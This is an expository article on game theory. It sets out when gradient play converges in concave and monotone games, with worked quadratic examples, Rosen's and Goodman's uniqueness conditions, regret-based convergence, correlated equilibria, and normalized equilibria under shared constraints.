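# Monotone games and the conditions under which gradient play converges

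## Gradient play and the question of convergence

Gradient play is a learning rule for games. Each player repeatedly changes its action by a small step in the direction that most increases its own payoff, treating the other players' current actions as fixed. A game is monotone, roughly, if two runs of this process from different starting points never move farther apart, provided the steps are very small. Mathematicians use monotonicity and a few related conditions to prove that gradient play converges to an equilibrium instead of circling it or diverging.

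The subject dates to Rosen (1965), who in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* wrote the players' adjustment as a system of differential equations and proved that, under a concavity condition, it converges to the game's unique equilibrium from any starting point. Interest has grown again because so much software now learns by following gradients while interacting with other software that does the same. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, list generative adversarial networks (two neural networks trained against each other) and multi-agent reinforcement learning as examples. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, add programs that set prices, place bids and order stock. They also point to counterexamples in which players who adjust without knowing each other's payoffs never find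 an equilibrium, so a rule like gradient play cannot be expected to find one in every game.

A single decision-maker who takes small gradient steps on a smooth concave function reaches its maximum, because each step raises the same function. In a game, each player's step also changes the functions that the others are trying to maximize. Mazumdar and colleagues stress that the players' combined motion need not follow the gradient of any function, and when it doesn't, the players may cycle.

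### Games, equilibria and the variational inequality

In a continuous game, each player i picks an action x_i from a closed convex set of real vectors. The action might be a price, a bid or a list of probabilities over finitely many moves. The payoff u_i(x) is smooth and depends on the joint action x = (x_1, …, x_N). The game is a concave game if each u_i is concave in x_i whatever the others do. This condition doesn't restrict how the other players' actions affect a player's payoff, and that influence can keep gradient play from converging.

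A Nash equilibrium is a joint action x* from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Rosen also proved that a concave game has at least one when the action sets are bounded.

Gradient play with step size η > 0 is the update

x_i ← Π_i[ x_i + η ∇_i u_i(x) ], for all players at once,

where ∇_i u_i is the gradient of player i's payoff in its own action and Π_i sends a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point. The projection is harmless: it never increases the distance between two points.

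Stack the negatives of these gradients, player by player, and the result is the pseudo-gradient F(x), so that the whole update reads x ← Π[x − ηF(x)]. The "pseudo" is there because F is usually not the gradient of anything. Conventions differ on the sign. Work on cost-minimising players, such as *Small-Gain Nash* (2025), arrives at this F directly, while many papers on payoffs keep the plus sign and turn every inequality round. With the minus sign, a game is monotone when

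(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all joint actions x and y.

The game Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits it into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and most of the theory follows from this split. For any vector v, v·Av = 0, so v·Jv = v·Sv. The difference F(x) − F(y) equals the average of J along the segment from y to x, applied to x − y. Together, these facts mean that a game is monotone exactly when S has no negative eigenvalue at any point. If A is zero everywhere, J is symmetric and the game is a potential game, in which the players are in effect all optimizing one common function.

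Equilibria have a description in terms of F too. The variational inequality asks for an allowed x* with

F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed x.

In a concave game with separate action sets, meaning that no player's choice limits what another may choose, its solutions are the Nash equilibria. The argument takes two lines:

1. If x* is an equilibrium, x_i* maximises player i's payoff over a convex set, so no allowed move points uphill: F_i(x*)·(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0. Add this up over the players.
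2. If x* solves the inequality, let x differ from x* in player i's action only. Then F_i(x*)·(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0, and by concavity player i's payoff after the move is at most u_i(x*) − F_i(x*)·(x_i − x_i*), hence at most u_i(x*).

The second line uses both assumptions. Separate action sets allow one player's action to change while the others stay fixed. Concavity lets us draw a conclusion about payoffs from a condition on slopes, and without it this step can fail. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, rewritten in terms of payoffs, u_1 = −x³ − xy and u_2 = xy. Both slopes are zero at the origin, so the origin solves the inequality, but player 1 gains by moving to any small negative x.

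### One family of games, four behaviours

Let two players each choose a single real number, x and y, with payoffs

u_1 = −a·x²/2 − b·x·y and u_2 = −a·y²/2 − c·x·y, where a ≥ 0.

Here a measures how sharply each player's payoff curves in their own action, while b and c measure how strongly each player's marginal payoff depends on the other's action. Write z = (x, y) for the joint action. Then F(z) = (ax + by, cx + ay) has the constant Jacobian [[a, b], [c, a]]. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues a + (b + c)/2 and a − (b + c)/2, so the game is monotone when |b + c|/2 ≤ a. When b = c, the game has the potential P = −a(x² + y²)/2 − bxy. The origin is always an equilibrium.

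One identity explains everything that follows. After a step of size η, with no constraints in the way, the squared distance from the origin is

|z|² − 2η F(z)·z + η²|F(z)|².

The middle term is the pull towards equilibrium, and monotonicity guarantees that it never moves play away from equilibrium. The last term is overshoot, which always works against convergence. For example, play might start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1.

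With (a, b, c) = (1, 0.5, 0.5), the game is monotone and has a potential. Up to a factor of two, it is the textbook duopoly in which two firms choose quantities and face a linear demand curve, with x and y measured from the equilibrium quantities. Each step multiplies the component of z along (1, 1) by 0.85 and the component along (1, −1) by 0.95. After 50 steps, the players are about 0.05 from the origin.

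In the game (1, 3, −3), player 1 wants to be on the opposite side from player 2, player 2 wants to be on the same side as player 1, and both dislike extreme actions. The game has no potential, since b and c differ. But b + c = 0, so the symmetric part is the identity matrix and F(z)·z = |z|². The game is therefore strongly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least μ times the squared distance between x and y for some μ > 0 (here μ = 1). Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − 2η + 10η², which is 0.9 at this step size, and the players spiral in to a distance of about 0.07 after 50 steps. At η = 0.2 the factor is 1 and they orbit forever. Above that they spiral out, so gradient play needs a small enough step even in a strongly monotone game.

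At (0, 1, −1), where a is zero, the game is zero-sum, with u_1 = −xy and u_2 = xy, and merely monotone: F(z)·z = 0 at every point. Nothing pulls the players toward the equilibrium, but they still overshoot, so each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + η². They spiral outward, reaching a distance of 1.28 after 50 steps and 1.64 after 100. A smaller step slows the spiral without stopping it. Gadjov and Pavel (2021) note in *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes* that the path of this game is a circle in the limit of infinitely small steps. Some methods do make play converge, and they all change the update rule in some way.

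Gradient play fails in the last setting, (1, 2, 2), for a different reason. The game has a potential, so the players cannot circle, but the symmetric part has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so the game is not monotone. The origin is still an equilibrium, since each player's best reply to 0 is 0, but it is also a saddle of the potential. Neither player can gain by moving alone, yet both gain if one moves up while the other moves down. Each step multiplies the part of z along (1, 1) by 0.7 and the part along (1, −1) by 1.1, so the players reach the origin only if they start with x = y. From (1, 0), they are 83 away from the origin after 50 steps.

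If both players must stay between −1 and 1, the same dynamics converge to one of the corners (1, −1) or (−1, 1) rather than to the origin. Both corners are equilibria.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play almost surely avoids a class of equilibria of this saddle type, in potential games as well as in general ones. The result holds when players start at a random point and see exact gradients, and also when they see unbiased estimates. They also simulated linear quadratic games, a standard test bed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and found many in which policy-gradient learners avoid the equilibrium.

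### What it means to converge

Last-iterate convergence means that the players' actions approach an equilibrium, while average convergence means only that the running average of those actions does. In two-player zero-sum games, the average can converge even when the actions don't, because it approaches equilibrium whenever both players' average regret goes to zero, and this can happen while the actions keep cycling.

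A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in hindsight, given what the others did. Under a no-regret rule, regret grows more slowly than T. According to *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), projected gradient steps achieve the best possible worst-case regret guarantee, whatever the other players do, provided the step size suits the number of rounds.

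Confine both players of the zero-sum game to the interval from −1 to 1. In hindsight, player 1's best fixed action would have earned T times |ȳ|, where ȳ is the average of player 2's actions, and player 2's would have earned T times |x̄|. What the two actually earned cancels, because the game is zero-sum. So

regret of player 1 + regret of player 2 = T·(|x̄| + |ȳ|),

and if both regrets grow more slowly than T, the averages must go to the equilibrium. Meanwhile the actual play spirals out until it meets the walls and then keeps looping. (With no walls and a fixed step even the average escapes in the end. At η = 0.1 it is about 0.26 from the origin after 100 steps and about 1.4 after 1,000.)

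Average convergence is enough for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium and can read off the average at the end. It is much less useful to players who live with the consequences of play. Lin and colleagues give the example of network users who each choose routes by a no-regret rule but may still switch between congested routes indefinitely. They argue that only last-iterate convergence describes the system's behavior. Gao and Pavel (2021), in *Second-Order Mirror Descent*, add that self-interested players have no reason to pool and play their averages, and that averaging can fail outside zero-sum games.

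In general games, no-regret play guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is a looser notion than Nash equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues point out that it can include strategies no sensible player would use. Sometimes average payoffs converge even when strategies do not. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* shows that, for two players with two moves each, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of one.

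Low regret and last-iterate convergence can also conflict within a single algorithm. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives a method for monotone games with a better last-iterate guarantee that holds without fixing the number of rounds in advance. In exchange, the method's regret bound is worse than the best known, though it still grows more slowly than T.

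### What the players can see

Every calculation so far assumed exact gradients, meaning that each player knows how its payoff would respond to a small change in its own action. A weaker assumption is that players have noisy gradients, which are right on average but carry random error, as when a player estimates the gradient from a sample of data. Bandit feedback is a still weaker assumption, under which a player sees only the payoff it received and has to work out the gradient by trying different actions. Bichler and colleagues regard bandit feedback as the realistic model for an online seller, which observes profit only at the price it set.

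Games that behave differently under exact gradients also respond differently to noise. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds constant random shocks of size σ to continuous-time gradient play. In the zero-sum setting (0, 1, −1), the expected squared distance from equilibrium grows without limit by 2σ² per unit of time, and the expected time for the players to get closer to equilibrium than they started is infinite. In a strongly monotone quadratic game with the same F as (1, 0, 0), the squared distance settles at σ² on average. The same calculation gives σ² for (1, 3, −3), because its rotation adds nothing to F(z)·z. Under persistent noise, strong monotonicity therefore keeps the players near equilibrium but does not make them converge to it exactly.

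Most convergence results for gradient methods in games rely on strong monotonicity, according to *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026). The other conditions weaken it or replace it with a different kind of structure. In the table, "product" means (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y), and the last column lists which of the settings above, taken without constraints, meet each condition.

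| Condition | What it requires | What it promises | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal strict concavity | For some positive player weights, the weighted F is strictly monotone | One equilibrium on bounded sets; the continuous-time dynamics reach it from any start | (1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 3, −3) |
| Strong monotonicity | Product at least μ times the squared distance between x and y | One equilibrium; with exact gradients and a small fixed step, the distance to it shrinks geometrically | (1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 3, −3) |
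| Cocoercivity | Product at least β times the squared length of F(x) − F(y) | Possibly many equilibria; the last iterate still converges if one exists and the step is small | (1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 3, −3) |
| Mere monotonicity | Product never negative, but sometimes zero for distinct x and y | Averages converge on bounded sets with suitable steps; actual play may not | (0, 1, −1) |
| Variational stability | F(x)·(x − x*) positive away from equilibrium | The last iterate converges on bounded sets, even with noisy gradients, if the steps shrink at the right rate | (1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 3, −3) |
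| Potential function | One function tracks every player's gain from moving alone | On bounded sets, small steps climb that function towards equilibria, though not necessarily a given one | (1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 2, 2) |
| Markov potential function | The same for long-run value, in games whose state changes over time | Gradient steps on policies reach approximate equilibria, under further assumptions | None (needs states) |
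| Lasry–Lions monotonicity | On the whole, crowding makes a choice less attractive | At most one equilibrium, in the strict form; suitable learning rules reach it | None (needs a continuum of players) |

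## Rosen's diagonal strict concavity

Every concave game has an equilibrium if its action sets are closed and bounded and its payoffs are continuous. Rosen proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that send each point of a closed, bounded, convex set to a subset of that set. Here the map sends a joint action x to all the joint actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions in x. This subset is never empty, because a continuous payoff has a maximum on a closed and bounded set. It is convex, because the maximisers of a concave function form a convex set. The theorem also requires that limits of best replies be best replies, which follows from the continuity of the payoffs. Kakutani's theorem then gives a joint action that is a best reply to itself, which is a Nash equilibrium.

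The proof doesn't show how to find the equilibrium, and there may be no fast way to do so. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. Its defining problem is to start at one end of a path through an exponentially large graph and find another end. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, the hardest kind in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

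The problem stays this hard when every payoff is a strongly concave polynomial of bounded degree and every action lies in a box. Each player in such a game has exactly one best reply to the others' actions, so the difficulty is in finding actions that are all best replies to one another. The result also limits what we can hope to prove about gradient play. The gradient of such a polynomial can be computed quickly, so if gradient play came close to an equilibrium of every concave game in a polynomial number of steps, it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

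### Uniqueness

Rosen's further condition compares the players' gradients at two joint actions, after giving each player i a positive weight r_i. Write F_r(x) = (r_1F_1(x), …, r_NF_N(x)). The game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of positive weights,

(F_r(x) − F_r(y))·(x − y) > 0 whenever x ≠ y.

Such a game cannot have two equilibria. Suppose x* and y* are both equilibria. Player i cannot gain by moving from x_i* towards y_i*, nor from y_i* towards x_i*, so

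F_i(x*)·(y_i* − x_i*) ≥ 0 and F_i(y*)·(x_i* − y_i*) ≥ 0.

Multiplying both inequalities by r_i and summing over all players gives (F_r(x*) − F_r(y*))·(x* − y*) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition unless x* = y*. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) pairs this argument with Kakutani's theorem in the same way. The weighting is valid because each player's inequality holds separately. With shared constraints, the inequalities may not hold separately, and Rosen's uniqueness theorem then covers only a special kind of equilibrium.

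Papadimitriou and colleagues call this condition "rather opaque" and leave open how hard it is to find the equilibrium of a game that meets it. They suspect that the problem belongs to CLS, a subclass of PPAD.

The condition also requires each player's payoff to be strictly concave in that player's own action, as Ui (2007) shows in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*. This is because when two joint actions x and y differ only in player i's part, the product reduces to r_i(F_i(x) − F_i(y))·(x_i − y_i), which is positive only if player i's marginal payoff falls strictly along every line.

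Diagonal strict concavity rules out every finite game in which players choose probabilities over moves. Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so F_i does not change when only x_i changes, and the product is zero. Even the prisoner's dilemma fails the condition, though each player has a dominant move. For finite games, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) give separate conditions for uniqueness that do not require dominant strategies.

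### The Jacobian test

Let J_r be the game Jacobian with player i's rows multiplied by r_i. By Rosen's test, the game is diagonally strictly concave for the weights r_i if J_r + J_rᵀ is positive definite at every joint action. Averaging J_r along the segment from y to x, as with J earlier, shows that the product in the condition is an average of positive numbers.

The converse fails, but only narrowly. If the action sets have interior points and the condition holds, the matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue anywhere, because two nearby joint actions separated in that direction would violate the inequality. It can have a zero eigenvalue. Consider

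u_1 = −x⁴/4 − xy and u_2 = −y⁴/4 + xy.

Here F = (x³ + y, y³ − x). For two joint actions (x, y) and (x′, y′), the cross terms cancel in the inner product of F(x, y) − F(x′, y′) with (x − x′, y − y′). The result is (x³ − x′³)(x − x′) + (y³ − y′³)(y − y′), which is positive unless the two actions are equal. But at the origin J_r has zeros on its diagonal whatever the weights, so the test fails.

An equilibrium can be unique even when Rosen's condition fails. Without constraints, the game (1, 2, 2) has only one equilibrium, and gradient play moves away from it. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, show that the condition fails for every choice of weights in a simple auction whose equilibrium is known to be unique.

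Even where the test holds, proving it can be difficult, because it must hold at every joint action. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) studies a game in which each of n players picks a number between zero and a cap. The test fails in general, but in extensive numerical trials it always held when the system's matrix was symmetric and had negative diagonal entries that each outweighed the rest of their row. The paper conjectures that the equilibrium is unique in that case but proves it only for two players. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) show in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is NP-hard.

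### What the weights add

In the quadratic family the symmetric part of J_r has r_1a and r_2a on its diagonal and (r_1b + r_2c)/2 off it. It is positive definite when a > 0 and

|r_1b + r_2c| < 2a√(r_1r_2).

In the game (1, 4, −0.2), player 1's marginal payoff depends heavily on player 2's action, while player 2's marginal payoff hardly depends on player 1's action. With equal weights the inequality becomes 3.8 < 2, which is false, so the game is not monotone. With weights (1, 20) the left side is 4 − 4 = 0, so the game satisfies Rosen's condition.

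Weighting a player's payoff amounts to changing its units. Measuring player 2's profit in nickels instead of dollars multiplies the payoff by 20. This changes no preference or equilibrium, but it makes the game monotone when it was not before. Rosen's condition does not depend on the choice of units.

Some games fail Rosen's condition for every choice of weights. If b and c have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, suitable weights exist as long as a > 0. If b and c have the same sign, the best choice is r_1/r_2 = c/b, which works only when bc < a². No weights work for (1, 2, 2), because bc = 4 and a² = 1. The zero-sum game (0, 1, −1) fails because a = 0.

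For a > 0, bc < a² is also the exact condition for gradient play with very small steps to converge to the origin from every starting point, because J has eigenvalues a ± √(bc). This equivalence does not hold in general. In the game u_1 = −x²/2 − xy, u_2 = xy, Rosen's condition fails for all weights because player 2's payoff is linear in y. Gradient play with small steps still spirals in to the origin, because the curvature of player 1's payoff damps the motion of both players.

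### Players out of equilibrium

Rosen described players who are not yet in equilibrium by the differential equation

dx_i/dt = −r_iF_i(x),

with one correction: at the edge of the allowed set, the equation drops any part of the motion that would carry the player outside. This is gradient play with infinitely small steps, in which player i moves at speed r_i.

When the action sets are separate, the proof that play converges does not require the speeds to match the weights in the condition. Let player i move at any fixed speed s_i > 0, and measure the distance to equilibrium by

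V(x) = Σ_i (r_i/s_i)|x_i − x_i*|².

1. Differentiating V along the motion gives dV/dt ≤ −2F_r(x)·(x − x*). The speeds cancel. The sign is ≤ because the correction at the edge removes only motion that does not lead towards x*, which lies inside the allowed set.
2. By diagonal strict concavity, F_r(x)·(x − x*) is greater than F_r(x*)·(x − x*) whenever x ≠ x*.
3. The second of these is at least zero, because x* is an equilibrium.

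So V falls until the players reach x*. It cannot level off earlier because, on bounded sets, it falls at a rate above some positive minimum outside a small ball around x*.

In Rosen's own equation s_i = r_i, so V is the ordinary squared distance. In ordinary gradient play all speeds are equal, so V weights player i's squared distance by r_i. For example, if play in (1, 4, −0.2) starts at (1, −1) with a step size of 0.1 and no constraints, the ordinary distance from equilibrium rises from 1.41 to 1.88 over the first five steps. But the weighted squared distance x² + 20y² is multiplied by 0.818 at every step, and after 50 steps the players are within about 0.03 of equilibrium.

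The theorem applies to continuous time, and diagonal strict concavity does not guarantee convergence with a fixed step size, however small. In the quartic game that failed the Jacobian test, the pull towards the origin shrinks with the fourth power of the distance, while the overshoot shrinks only with the square, so the overshoot is larger close to the origin. At a step size of 0.1, the players end up circling the origin at a distance of roughly 0.26.

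### Goodman's condition

Goodman (1980), in *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points*, gave a sufficient condition that one can often check by looking at the payoffs. It has these parts:

- each u_i is strictly concave in player i's own action;
- each u_i is convex in the other players' actions, taken together;
- for some positive weights, the total W = Σ r_iu_i is concave in all the actions jointly.

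The derivation splits the second derivatives of each payoff. Let A_i be the matrix of second derivatives of u_i in player i's own action, C_i the matrix of its second derivatives in everyone else's, and H the matrix of second derivatives of W. For any direction v, write v_i for player i's part and v_−i for the rest. Then

2v·J_rv = −Σ r_i v_i·A_iv_i + Σ r_i v_−i·C_iv_−i − v·Hv.

Expanding v·Hv verifies this. Each payoff contributes an own-action term, twice a cross term and a term in the others' actions. The left side contains each own-action term and each cross term twice, all with a minus sign. If every A_i is negative definite, which is slightly more than strict concavity, the first sum is positive for every nonzero v. The other two terms are at least zero by the remaining parts of Goodman's condition, so the game passes Rosen's test.

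In economic terms, a player's own action must have diminishing returns. Convexity in the others' actions means that, where those actions do harm, each further unit hurts less than the one before. Under the condition on W, the average of two joint actions gives the group a weighted total at least as high as the average of their two totals, so the group cannot gain by alternating between extreme joint actions.

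Contests fit this description well. Suppose each contestant receives a share of a prize equal to its share of total effort, and its payoff is that amount minus its own effort. Its own effort has diminishing returns, and each additional unit of rivals' effort lowers its payoff by less. The shares add up to one, so with equal weights W is the prize minus total effort. The description fails when every rival makes zero effort, because one contestant then takes the whole prize at any positive effort. Many later papers that cite Goodman's *Note* are about contests and conflict on networks.

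Two-player zero-sum games with strictly concave payoffs also qualify, however strongly the players affect each other. W is zero under equal weights, and each payoff is convex in the opponent's action because the opponent's payoff is concave in it. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) extends uniqueness to games that are zero-sum apart from terms a player cannot influence. It contrasts this result with Rosen's test, which it says restricts the cross-derivatives. With two players and equal weights, the cross-derivatives cancel, so the contrast disappears.

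Goodman's condition is stricter than Rosen's. In the quadratic family, when b and c have the same sign, it requires bc ≤ a²/4 instead of bc < a². The textbook duopoly is exactly on this boundary. When the firms' costs are equal, industry profit depends only on total output, so moving output between them leaves W unchanged. Strict concavity must also hold for every player. In *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) study a closely related class and state that it meets Rosen's condition when only one player's payoff is strictly concave. The game u_1 = −x²/2 − xy, u_2 = xy is a counterexample to that claim.

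### Correlated play

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player can gain by using a rule to replace its recommended actions with others. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, proved that a potential game with bounded action sets and a strictly concave potential has only one such equilibrium. Ui extended this to all games with bounded action sets that satisfy Rosen's condition, and allowed each player's weight to vary with that player's own action. In all these games, the only correlated equilibrium is to play x* with certainty, so following a mediator cannot improve on x*.

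Ui's argument uses the same inequality as the stability proof. Suppose player i always shifts its recommended action a small fraction t of the way towards x_i*. To first order, the expected gain is t times the average of F_i(x)·(x_i − x_i*). The weighted sum of these averages over the players is the average of F_r(x)·(x − x*). Unless the mediator always recommends x*, this sum is positive, so at least one player gains by deviating.

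Ordinary no-regret play has a weaker guarantee. It converges only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Rosen's condition does not make the coarse correlated equilibrium unique. For (1, 0.8, 0.8) with both actions between −1 and 1, a mediator could choose (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Each player earns 0.3 on average by obeying and at most zero from any fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1, on hearing "1", knows that player 2 will play −1 and would earn 0.32 by playing 0.8 instead.

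This game fails Goodman's condition, which does guarantee that the average of no-regret play approaches the equilibrium. Let x̄ be the players' average joint action. The condition makes W concave, so the players' average weighted total payoff is at most W(x̄). It also makes each player's payoff convex in the others' actions, so a fixed action x_i′ would on average have earned at least u_i(x_i′, x̄_−i). The weighted sum of the average regrets is therefore at least the weighted sum of what each player could gain by deviating from x̄. If the average regrets vanish, x̄ approaches the equilibrium.

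### Different names for the condition

Authors use the same few words for different conditions, and some apply different words to Rosen's.

| Work | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen | Strictly concave game | Diagonally strictly concave |
| Ui | Strictly monotone payoff gradient | The strict inequality with equal weights; the weighted version has its own name |
| Leon and colleagues | Diagonally strictly concave | The strict inequality with equal weights |
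| Leon and colleagues | Strictly monotone | The Jacobian test with equal weights |
| Bervoets and colleagues | Diagonally strictly concave | The strict inequality for some positive weights |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Diagonally dominant | Rosen's special class |

Because of these differences, some games meet one definition but not another. The game (1, 4, −0.2) is diagonally strictly concave as Bervoets and colleagues use the term, but not as Leon and colleagues do. The quartic game is strictly monotone in Ui's sense but not in theirs. A theorem about "strictly monotone games" may therefore assume a definite Jacobian or only a strict inequality, and it may or may not allow weights.

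## Shared constraints and normalized equilibria

In the games so far, each player could choose any action in its own set, whatever the others did. In many real problems, the actions open to one player depend on what the others do. When a regulator caps the total pollution in a river, for example, the amount one factory may discharge depends on how much the others discharge. Users of a communication link also share a limited capacity, as do electric cars charging from one transformer. Under such shared limits, even a strongly monotone game can have infinitely many equilibria, and the way gradient play enforces the limit affects which one it reaches.

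A generalized Nash equilibrium is an allowed joint action in which no player can gain by switching to another action that the other players' choices allow. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) traces the idea to Debreu's 1952 work and to Arrow and Debreu's model of a market economy. In that model, prices determine what each consumer can afford, and a fictitious extra player sets the prices.

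When all players face the same limit, a single set X contains the allowed joint actions, and player i may choose any x_i that keeps the joint action in X. The theory below assumes that X consists of the joint actions with h(x) ≤ 0 for a convex function h, which makes X convex. Facchinei and Kanzow consider this a strong assumption that in practice probably holds only for linear limits, such as a cap on a weighted total.

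### From one equilibrium to a continuum

An example in Paccagnan's *Distributed control and game design* (2018) has two players who choose x and y between 0 and 1. Rewritten as payoffs, it is

u_1 = −x²/2 + xy and u_2 = −y² − xy.

Here F = (x − y, x + 2y). The symmetric part of its Jacobian is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so the game is strongly monotone. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to play 0, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

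Now suppose the players must together supply at least one unit, so that x + y ≥ 1. Player 2 supplies as little as it can, 1 − x. Player 1 still wants to match y but must supply at least 1 − y, so it plays the larger of y and 1 − y. Every point (x, 1 − x) with x between 1/2 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium. The constraint has replaced the single equilibrium with a line segment of equilibria, although F has not changed.

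Rosen's uniqueness argument for separate action sets relies on each player being able to move alone from one equilibrium towards the other, which the shared constraint prevents here. Both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) are equilibria, but player 1 cannot move from 0.9 to 0.6 while player 2 supplies only 0.1.

The optimality conditions show how large the set of equilibria is. If player i's action is not at the edge of its own set, then at an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the constraint,

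∇_i u_i(x*) = λ_i ∇_i h(x*), with λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 if the limit has slack.

The multiplier λ_i is player i's shadow price for the limit, the rate at which its payoff would rise if the limit were slightly looser for that player alone. Each of the N players has its own shadow price, so a binding limit adds N unknowns but only one equation, h(x) = 0. Shikhman (2022), in *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria*, notes that each binding shared limit therefore typically adds N − 1 dimensions to the set of equilibria. With two players and one limit, the set is a line. Along the segment in Paccagnan's example, λ_1 = 2x − 1 and λ_2 = 2 − x, so every equilibrium has a different pair of shadow prices.

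A limit that doesn't bind doesn't cause this problem. *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (Kim and Ferris, 2018) uses an example in which N users send traffic through a channel of capacity 1, and each earns its own traffic times the unused capacity. At the only equilibrium, each user sends 1/(N + 1). This leaves 1/(N + 1) of the capacity unused, so every shadow price is zero. The cap doesn't prevent overuse, though. When N is large, the users would earn far more in total if their combined traffic were 1/2.

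### Rosen's normalized equilibrium

Rosen restored uniqueness by tying the players' shadow prices together. Give each player a positive weight r_i and require

λ_i = Λ/r_i for every player i,

where Λ is one common multiplier for the limit. This adds exactly the N − 1 missing equations. An equilibrium that satisfies them is a normalized equilibrium for the weights r_i, and players with larger weights have lower shadow prices. If there are several shared limits, each has its own Λ, but the weights stay the same.

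Multiplying player i's optimality condition by r_i gives r_iF_i(x*) + Λ∇_i h(x*) = 0. Together, these equations say that x* solves the variational inequality

F_r(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where F_r is again the weighted pseudo-gradient. With equal weights, this is the original variational inequality over the shared set, and its solution is the variational equilibrium. (Facchinei and Kanzow warn that many authors call this special case the normalized equilibrium.)

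A normalized equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights if the payoffs are concave, X is bounded and some joint action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Shikhman gives Rosen's proof:

1. For a joint action x, find the joint actions y in X that maximise Σ r_iu_i(y_i, x_−i). Each payoff treats player i as the only one who moves, but the moves together must stay within the limit.
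2. By Kakutani's theorem, some x* is its own maximiser.
3. The maximisation in step 1 is a single problem, so at x* it has a single multiplier Λ for each shared limit. Dividing Λ by r_i gives player i's shadow price.

The normalized equilibrium is also unique if F_r is strictly monotone for the chosen weights. Rosen's uniqueness argument works again here, because two normalized equilibria for the same weights would solve the same variational inequality over the same set. With separate action sets, the weights were only a device in the proof, and any that worked gave the same equilibrium. Now different weights can give different equilibria, as they do in Paccagnan's example:

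| Equilibrium | Shadow prices | Weights | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 and 1.5 | None | 0.125 and −0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 and 1.2 | 2 to 1 | −0.16 and −0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | Equal | −0.5 and 0 |

No weights make (0.5, 0.5) a normalized equilibrium, because player 1's shadow price there is zero and player 2's is not. Shikhman gives other examples of equilibria that are not normalized for any weights, and shows that they persist when the payoffs and constraints change slightly.

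### Gradient play under a shared limit

Gradient play needs a rule for steps that violate the shared constraint. One rule is to move the joint action to the nearest point of X. If F is strongly monotone and the steps are small enough, play then converges to the variational equilibrium, for the same reason as with separate sets.

This rule can move a player against its own interest. In Paccagnan's example, starting from (0.6, 0.4) with η = 0.1, both players first reduce their supply, to 0.58 and 0.26. The total is then 0.16 short of the required 1, so the projection adds 0.08 to each, giving (0.66, 0.34). Player 1 ends up supplying more than before, even though its own gradient step reduced its supply. Repeated steps move the players along the segment to (1, 0).

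With a shared constraint, the players' learning speeds also affect where play ends, which they did not with separate action sets. If player i's steps are s_i times as large as the standard step, joint projection comes to rest only where the variational inequality holds for s_iF_i, that is, at a normalized equilibrium with weights s_i. Under this rule, the faster learner bears less of the burden of the shared constraint. For example, when player 1 learns twice as fast as player 2, they settle at (0.8, 0.2) instead of (1, 0).

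Under a different rule, each player projects only its own action onto the set that is feasible given the others' current actions. Every generalized equilibrium is then a fixed point, and players who start at (0.6, 0.4) stay there. But the players can jointly violate the shared constraint, because when there is a little slack, each may use all of it at the same time.

The economist Ichiishi objected in 1983 that such a model is not really a game, since players cannot know their own options until they know the others' choices. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that players may have some mechanism for keeping within the limit, and that the model is useful anyway for designing rules and taxes.

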